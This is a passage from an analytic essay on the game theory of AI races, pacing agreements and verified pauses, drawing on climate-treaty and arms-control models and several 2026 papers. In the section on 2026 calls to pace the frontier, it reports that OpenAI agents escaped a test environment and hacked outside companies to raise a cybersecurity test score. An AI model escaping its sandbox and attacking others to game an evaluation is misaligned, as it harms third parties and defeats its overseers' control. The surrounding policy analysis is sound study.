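Even when safety is a public good and states can free-ride, a few powerful states may have enough at stake to provide it by themselves, as the United States had with cuts in CFCs. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that such states might set safety standards that suit their own interests and also protect others, but warn that acting separately could intensify a race.

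Unilateral action works better for safety research than for restraint. A state that publishes a way to test dangerous systems helps its rival without necessarily giving up its lead. A state that stops building gives its rival a better chance of winning the race, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, stopping lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than three percentage points. Even a rich state cannot secure restraint on its own if its rival keeps building.

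Restraint among researchers may be easier. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model people who decide whether to follow ethical guidelines that require some personal sacrifice. If too few do, everyone in the group risks a loss, much as in the experiments with a common fund. Cooperation is most likely in small groups, when following the guidelines requires little sacrifice and people think failure would be risky. But the model describes individuals who copy more successful colleagues, not governments competing for power, and LaCroix and Mohseni caution against transferring conclusions wholesale from models of climate change.

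Sharing safety research can also create risk, because a cautious state may deploy a powerful system once an advance makes it less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that such advances are more likely to reduce overall risk when enmity between states is high. Bitter rivals may already be using their most powerful systems, so they have nothing riskier to switch to.

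## Restraint kept up by the threat of retaliation

Most models of an AI race treat restraint as a single decision, but real governments choose repeatedly, and a state that cheats this year faces its rival's response next year. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and it can give players a selfish reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for proceeding alone, 3 for joint restraint and 2 if both proceed, and call these T, C and P. Suppose two states play it every year. Each restrains itself as long as both always have, and proceeds forever after any breach, a rule known as a grim trigger. Let δ again be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. A state that cheats gains T − C once and loses C − P in every later year. The threat deters it if

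T − C ≤ δ(C − P)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

Here the right-hand side is ½. If δ is 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 over all years and cheating is worth 7, so the state keeps its promise. If δ is 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.3, so it cheats.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the arrangement will survive. A government that values next year at 95 per cent of this one, but sees a 40 per cent chance that a war or an election will end the arrangement by then, has a δ of only 0.57. If both states know which year will be the last, cooperation unravels from the start. Nobody can punish a breach after the final year, so both states proceed in that year. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the year before, so both proceed then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

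Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to proceed every year whatever happens, each state's best reply is still to proceed.

### Keeping a climate promise

Harstad uses the same threat to study compliance with climate treaties and finds that compliance behaves differently from participation. In the small-coalition model, a larger treaty is harder to hold together because its members make deeper, costlier cuts. If the promised cut stays the same, however, a larger treaty is easier to enforce, because a country that cheats risks losing the cuts of more partners. Suppose each member promises three units of abatement beyond what it would do alone, with the costs and benefits of the ten-country example. A country then complies if δ is at least 0.5 in a treaty with four members, or at least 0.17 in a treaty with ten.

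Harstad then allows for undetected breaches and temporary punishments. In the two-state example, a state with a 50 per cent chance of being caught complies only if its δ is at least 0.67, rather than 0.5. At a 10 per cent chance, the minimum is 0.91. If the other state always detects a breach but punishes it for only two years, the minimum is 0.62. A one-year punishment does not deter cheating, because the cheat gains 1 now and loses only 1 later.

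The prospect of early forgiveness can weaken the threat. Once the punishment begins, each state gets 2 a year, and each could get 3 if both resumed restraint. Neither wants to resume alone, but both would be willing to negotiate a fresh start, and a government that expects those talks has less to fear from cheating. A threat to stop cutting emissions has the same weakness.

A treaty can reduce the problem by using a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose the cheat must restrain itself alone for one year while its partner proceeds, after which cooperation resumes. The partner gets 4 that year, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheat gets only 1, but it accepts if δ is at least ½, because refusing would raise its payoff by 1 now and lower it by 2 a year later, when it served the punishment. Under an AI agreement, the cheat might have to stop while its rival caught up, which it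 would be reluctant to do if its lead were already large.

Clean technology also affects compliance. A country with plenty of wind power gains less from burning extra coal, so it is less tempted to cheat on its emissions. But countries may also promise to build the wind farms, and they can break that promise too. Harstad calculates how much countries must value the future to keep each promise if the treaty asks for the best possible cuts and investments. This again depends on χ, the relative steepness of the cost of clean technology.

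| χ | Weight needed to keep the investment promise | Weight needed to keep the emissions promise |
|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **1** | 0 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 0 | 0.40 |

When clean technology is expensive, countries are most likely to break a climate treaty by emitting too much. If governments are too impatient to keep to the ideal treaty, the best one they can enforce makes them invest more in clean technology than their emissions alone would justify, solely to reduce the temptation to pollute. Harstad, Lancia and Russo, in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, add that such a treaty should limit investment in adaptation as well as in drilling equipment. A country with good sea walls would suffer less from a warmer world, so the threat that others will retaliate by polluting deters it less.

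Russo, Harstad and Lancia find in *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties* that the advice reverses when clean technology is cheap, and countries must limit or tax green investment to keep future punishment credible. A country that has replaced all its coal plants cannot convincingly threaten to burn more coal. This result depends on pollution being the only available punishment, since countries that could use tariffs instead would not need to keep old power stations.

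This tension would be sharper in an AI treaty. A state that had dismantled its laboratories could no longer threaten to resume the race, but keeping them ready would also leave it prepared for a breakout.

### When one breach can end the game

The threat of retaliation deters a state from cheating only if the other states will still be able to hurt it afterwards. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state with a decisive lead in AI might no longer need the international system and might care much less how other states treated it.

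Suppose a breach has some chance of giving the side that cheats a lead that guarantees it a payoff of 4 every year, whatever its rival does. Otherwise, the rival catches up and both get 2.

| Chance that a breach brings a decisive lead | Weight on the next year needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.50 |
| **25%** | 0.67 |
| **40%** | 0.83 |
| **50% or more** | No weight is enough |

Patience normally sustains cooperation, but it also makes a government value a permanent prize more. Above 50 per cent, even a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat.

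No climate treaty has this problem. A country that secretly burns coal for five years ends up somewhat richer, but its partners can still retaliate by ending their own emissions cuts or taxing its exports. It is less certain whether AI has the problem. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a leader in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, and a state that loses the AI race can remain dangerous if its nuclear weapons still work.

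### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

Retaliation became a practical question in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown but, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the statement, which he quotes, both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

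Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could have caused catastrophic damage. He does not want training to stop. His plan has three steps:

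- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one another's compliance

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call for a slowdown on the day the essay appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

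Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader has more to gain from freezing everyone's position, but that does not make the danger less real. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

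The debate has since moved towards legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's second essay proposes principles for a law, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Prompted by the September essay, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

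In the model, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for advances in alignment research or in society's preparedness, moves forward at a constant speed g, which is less than 1.

There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, which may jump at the threshold and then grows with the gap between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even if the firms pause, a system beyond the threshold stays risky until safety catches up.

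Each unit of capability raises a firm's profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than keeping level with the threshold. If both firms race, each one's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep level. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. These two quantities divide the model into three regions.

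Suppose, for example, that a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10, that safety advances at half the maximum speed, and that the yearly risk is the same at any distance beyond the threshold.

| Yearly risk beyond the threshold | Possible equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Only racing | Even joint pacing pays less than a joint race |
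| **5% to 10%** | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but neither wants to slow down for a rival that never will |
| **Above 10%** | Only pacing | A leader would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing |

In the low-risk region, firms cannot sustain a promise to pace forever. A firm that breaks away from a tie faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does.

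Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits, and the two then advance at the speed of safety. The middle region resembles an assurance game, because the leader's willingness to wait depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe for good, but if it races on, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed down.

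Faster safety research favours pacing because a firm gives up less by waiting. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of the maximum speed, the two dividing lines in the example would fall to 1 and 2 per cent. A late start works against pacing. If the leading firm is already far beyond the threshold, it may race on even under the rules of the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long exposure to disaster and a long delay in growth.

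Fudenberg and Koh also examine the grim trigger, in which both firms threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing. This threat can sustain pacing if each firm's payoff from pacing is at least as high as its payoff from a joint race, and the risk never rises above the upper dividing line. The payoff for cheating doesn't enter the condition because each firm sees the other's progress instantly, so a cheat gets no head start.

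Real companies, however, use their newest models internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it, and it brings profit and risk only after deployment. A firm can therefore race undetected until it deploys the first model it built by racing, and by then it has a lead that its rival can never close if both race. No pacing agreement survives when the risk is low, while at high risk an agreement survives however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough.

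In the illustration, if firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 6 per cent, pacing survives a delay of up to about two years. At 8 per cent, the limit is about eight years. AI profits and risks may change much faster than this. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the two-year limit would fall to about eleven weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This supports the first step in Amodei's plan, but only if the findings reach the other firm, because a confidential report to the host company does not shorten the delay.

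### From firms to states

The players in this model are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The race in the model has no end point, so a firm that falls behind earns less but can always keep developing and can still threaten to race. A state could not count on being able to do this if its rival gained a decisive lead. Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, and cooperation in the threshold experiments collapsed when players did not know this.

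Some assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Its firms count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of risk. A government might care more about its own population than a company does.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, restraint is certain to be rational only in the high-risk region. In the middle region, it is rational for a country only if it expects the other to show restraint too.

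The United States and China could not threaten each other equally. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and argues that this gives the United States room to slow down. The same advantage makes an American threat to resume racing more frightening than a Chinese one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. A threat may get China to negotiate, but China will still need a way to punish the United States if it later breaks the deal.

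### Slowing the cheat down

A punishment can also slow the cheater instead of speeding up the victim. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams may first promise each other to develop AI safely. If one team breaks the promise, the other can slow it down, but doing so also slows the punisher somewhat. Teams that never promised face no penalty.

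In the model's main example, unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development. If it carries more than a 78 per cent risk of losing everything, teams tend to choose safety even without penalties. Below 33 per cent, the teams as a group do better by taking the risk. Between those figures, teams take risks that leave them worse off as a group. In that range, promises backed by penalties produce more safe development than penalties alone. Such promises also avoid discouraging risks that benefit the teams as a group. However, the model assumes that a disaster ruins only the team that caused it, so it does not count any harm to the public.

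In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply a much harsher version of this idea to states. They argue that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they fear both a victorious enemy and a system that nobody controls. Knowing this, each state should hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

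Sabotage avoids the main weakness of the grim trigger because it comes before the lead is decisive, but it has to be likely to work. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to a state, a successful bid for the lead 4 and a sabotaged bid 2. The state holds back if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that its rivals will stop it. If a successful bid is worth 10, the threshold rises to about 88 per cent. Rivals that would detect 80 per cent of bids and stop 70 per cent of those they detected would stop 56 per cent overall, enough to deter a bid worth 4 but not one worth 10.

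### Hidden projects, escalation and vague red lines

Rivals cannot sabotage a project they have not found. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute inside another country. Even when rivals know about a data centre, they can learn little from that about the models running in it, and a state might make the crucial advance with better software on chips it already has. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spies alone. The largest projects also need so much electricity and so many chips and staff that hiding them completely would be difficult. This reply is convincing for a huge new training site, but much less so for a discreet change in how an existing site is used.

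Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war, and even a cyberattack could spread to power grids or hospitals. Suppose doing nothing is worth 1 to a state, successful sabotage 2, and a war −20. The state will carry out its threat only if the chance of war is below about 5 per cent. If it expects doing nothing to end in its domination, worth −5, it will accept a chance of up to about 32 per cent. The threat is therefore most believable when the state most fears domination, which is also when it would accept the greatest risk of war.

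Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation, from spying to open attack, as nuclear rivals did for their crises, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would limit the damage, but covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. The victim may not know whether a failed training run was caused by an attack, a fault or its own AI agents. If it guesses wrongly, it may ignore a real warning or retaliate against a country that did nothing.

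The hardest objection is that a bid for dominance is difficult to identify. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI systems improve in small steps, and the same system may serve both a hospital and an army. One possible red line is AI that does the research needed to build its successors with little human help. But Amodei reports that AI is already the main driver of faster progress, so a rival would have to judge how much automation crosses that line.

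The threshold models suggest that a vague red line may not hold a government back. If the line could be anywhere in a wide range, a government may keep taking steps that each add only a little to the chance of attack. Defenders of the proposal can answer that nuclear deterrence also survived vague red lines, and that a state unsure where the line is may stay well back from it. A visible limit would still work better, and the speed limit in Amodei's second essay could be a starting point if governments could agree on how to measure it.

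### Reassuring a frightened rival

Patell and Guest look for ways to make a rival less likely to attack. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten another country's survival.

Making sacrifices is not enough to show that a state on its way to dominance is peaceful. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early, so it would willingly make the same sacrifices. Promises have a similar problem, because a state could gain far more by breaking them than it would lose in reputation. Its intentions can also change under the next government or as it gains power.

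Penalties that depend on later conduct are more promising. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. It could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, though developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable and rivals could not easily check them. Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival certain that the United States would gain a decisive lead and wanted to abuse it.

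Most rivals will be less certain than that. Suppose a government sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the government's independence. The overall risk of losing its independence this way is 10 per cent. If reassurance halved only the 40 per cent figure, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be enough to make a risky attack on a data centre look worse than holding back.

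## A verified pause between two powers

The threat of retaliation deters a state from cheating only if its rival discovers the breach in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time a rival would have to respond if two AI powers paused together, and how much monitoring they would need. In the model, one country leads and the other follows. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either may secretly resume development.

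The starting figures in Gan's example come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. In the example, the leader is six months ahead and the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

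### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's models and methods. Learning from the leader closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At first, this learning accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

In a simplified version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. The ratio of the progress it gets from the leader to the progress it makes itself, measured at the moment the leader stops, is u. Catching up then takes (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lead. If the follower gets four fifths of its progress from the leader, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead. If it learns nothing from the leader, it closes a six-month lead in six months.

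The leader can therefore pause alone for about a year before the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer, and most of its benefit comes from that extra time. Gan's simulation gives an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for a year, and 27 per cent if both pause for a year. A two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7 per cent, and a three-year pause to 2.3 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than top human experts in every field can also remove the danger from its rival's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

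### The two tests

Gan then uses a separate game, with milder risks, to ask whether two governments would agree to pause.

| Payoffs to leader, follower | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of the control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. A country that succeeds in advancing alone gets all the control, for a payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while the country that paused gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without monitoring, this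 is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, but both do better if both pause.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the two countries race if the follower refuses it. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Inspectors discover a breach at a random time, at an average rate of m a month. If they discover it within the response window, the other country can restart its own programme, which gives both countries the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because that country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

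The first test is whether monitoring deters a breakout. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q on average, and complying is worth 2.5. Cheating stops paying once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. (The same ratio gives the minimum weight on the future in a repeated game with these payoffs.)

The chance that inspectors miss a breach throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach, but the risk of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating.

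The second test is whether both countries still prefer the agreement once monitoring is included. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from a race. The agreement can pass both tests if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

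### What a 32 per cent chance does not provide

A government that cheated despite this level of monitoring would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It might cheat because it valued victory more than its rival realised, or because it underestimated the inspectors. A country that depends on the agreement for its security may therefore want far more monitoring than deterrence requires.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for a higher chance of detection, about 90 per cent for a significant diversion of nuclear material. In Gan's example, a 90 per cent chance of detection within 12 months would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if the two countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, they could reach only a 49 per cent chance.

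Supporters of a pause expect cheats to do worse than this. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes an estimate, apparently the group's own, that a covert project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of victory in the group's scenario. With Gan's payoffs, cheating would then be worth about 1.2, less than half as much as complying. The reader objects that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the covert project succeeded. This would make sense for a government that cared more about holding its rival back than about the risk of a catastrophe, but Gan's players rank the outcomes differently.

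Passing both tests also does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Suppose the chance of timely detection is 40 per cent. Leaving out the cost of monitoring, which both countries have already paid, each country faces these payoffs:

| Payoff to one country | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.50 | 0.76 |
| **It advances** | 2.32 | 1.00 |

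Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country will pause if it sees at least a 57 per cent chance that its rival will. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, it would have to be certain that its rival will pause, because cheating on a rival that complies is worth exactly as much as complying. With a 49 per cent chance of detection, it needs only 36 per cent confidence in its rival, but monitoring would use up the whole gain from cooperating. Gan's minimum is therefore the least monitoring that could work, and governments that distrust each other would need more.

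### Why the pause becomes harder to keep

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips and data centres, which they can use to serve customers or do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that cheats after two years starts with the same AI it had when the pause began, but does its own research four times as fast. But it learns from the leader no faster than before, so its catch-up time falls only by about half.

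| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff left to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The gap between the two countries' AI systems does not change during the pause, so a government that watched only that gap would see no warning.

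A fixed standard for inspectors could fail in the same way. If inspectors take ten months to detect a breach, the leader can still respond to one that began on the first day of the pause, but by the time they detect one that began a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Nuclear inspectors also work with deadlines. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's definition of "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. For a given material, that time depends mainly on chemistry and engineering and changes slowly. Inspectors of an AI pause would have to revise their deadline as the stock of chips grew.

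The AI Futures Project calls compute that piles up during an agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel very rapid progress once the agreement ends. The group's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example.

### What would move the date

Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions, changing one at a time and keeping the planned pause at 36 months.

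| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **The other country needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The leader expects 55 per cent of the control in a race** | 10.8 |
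| **The follower has as much compute as the leader** | Never |

Requiring both countries to put equal effort into safety research helps because the follower otherwise learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. In Gan's simulation, a treaty with this requirement cuts the risk after a three-year pause by about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so a response window of 5.4 months is enough.

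If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough. In that case, the game stops applying at 31.8 months, because a follower that cheated later could not catch up before the pause's scheduled end.

A follower that is six months behind but has equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the normal cost of monitoring the agreement could never begin. The United States and China are further apart. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. At that ratio, Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader gives a catch-up time of about 11 months, and the agreement could hold for about ten months. China does learn from American models, which would shorten both periods.

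### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, deterrence would require a 54 per cent chance of timely detection. Both countries would also be willing to pay more for monitoring, but the agreement would still fail shortly before the end of the first year.

Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from a model of research but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. That window could shrink too, because the leader's compute also grows. If the window starts at 12 months and shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4.

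The game also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. Yet in the simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months is still the first to build AI better than top experts, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it brings a military advantage it can use at once.

A third assumption probably makes the catch-up time shrink too fast. Gan assumes the follower can secretly use its whole research programme, but if inspectors were watching the declared chips, it could use only hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that on the order of a million AI chips may be unaccounted for, out of about 20 million produced. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because the compute available for cheating grows, so it would stop shrinking if inspectors could keep the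 hidden stock from growing.

The threat to restart may also lack credibility, because a government that greatly fears an AI race has good reason to want a pause but is reluctant to punish a breach by restarting. If a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation, a country that discovered a breach could regain strategic control worth only 0.4 by restarting, while its development costs would rise by 0.6. It would therefore keep waiting, and a rival that knew this could cheat safely. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With these risks and the normal cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

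Finally, inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors might mistake safety research or ordinary customer use for a secret advance, and the race could restart even though nobody had cheated. But a real pause could also be more stable than the one in the game, because Gan models a single round of decisions, and governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

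### When inspection endangers the country inspected

Monitoring may cost much less than Gan assumes. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what it does in Gan's example, a response window of three weeks would be enough.

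But Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat those resources as negligible and argue that inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the country they are visiting. An agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

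In their model, only this conflict can make an agreement impossible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, each could respond to the other's arming at least as well as it could without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the programmes also protected him. American intelligence officers had joined earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials misread his refusals as evidence that he still had something to hide, and this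 contributed to the war of 2003. A government that refused to open its AI laboratories might likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to cheating.

Between the world wars, the great powers avoided the problem by limiting weapons they could see from outside. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so the naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed them, because a factory that made civil aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but it can switch uses as the aircraft factory could, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model.

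The United States and the Soviet Union compromised on inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two sides settled on more limited visits and a sensor outside a missile factory. The sensor could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An AI treaty would similarly need equipment that could detect forbidden training without exposing the model.

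In Gan's game, the gain from cooperation has to cover the cost of monitoring, and any loss of security would add to that cost. The agreement cannot start if the total is more than about 1.7 times the assumed level, so a security loss worth three quarters of the resource cost would be enough to prevent it. This calculation may understate the problem, because a rival may gain from the other country's loss of security. For example, details of a data centre's layout and power supply would help a rival considering sabotage.

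Inspectors could also leak research methods, which would help the follower catch up. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so leaks would shorten it. The AI Futures Project nevertheless recommends that an international agreement make all AI research public, which would make verification easier and give companies less reason to pursue capabilities. A leading country would then have less time to respond to a breach, but a better chance of detecting it within that time.

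A neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether each country was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out, which the United Nations inspectors in Iraq failed to do. They also find that open societies are easier to monitor from outside. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. The United States and China could disagree about inspections for the same reason.

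### Why climate treaties can wait for the figures

Discovering a breach late does much less harm in a climate agreement. Suppose a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions secretly emits 10 per cent more than it promised for a year, raising world emissions that year by 1 per cent. Five years of emissions at current levels add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so the breach adds roughly 0.0002°C. If the other countries find out two years later, they can still impose a tariff or demand that the country make up the excess, for example by emitting 2 per cent less than it promised for five years. A breach just short of a climate threshold could do more damage, though one country's excess in a single year would seldom push the world past it.

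Climate monitoring also reveals fewer secrets, since fuel and trade statistics are enough for most estimates and inspectors don't have to enter laboratories or military bases. The figures are weakest for forests, but satellite images of forests seldom give a rival a military advantage.

A climate treaty can also become easier to keep over time. Harstad found that clean technology built during a treaty can reduce the temptation to break it. Chips built during an AI pause increase that temptation unless the agreement limits chips too.

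## A draft treaty against superintelligence: checks, enforcement and exit

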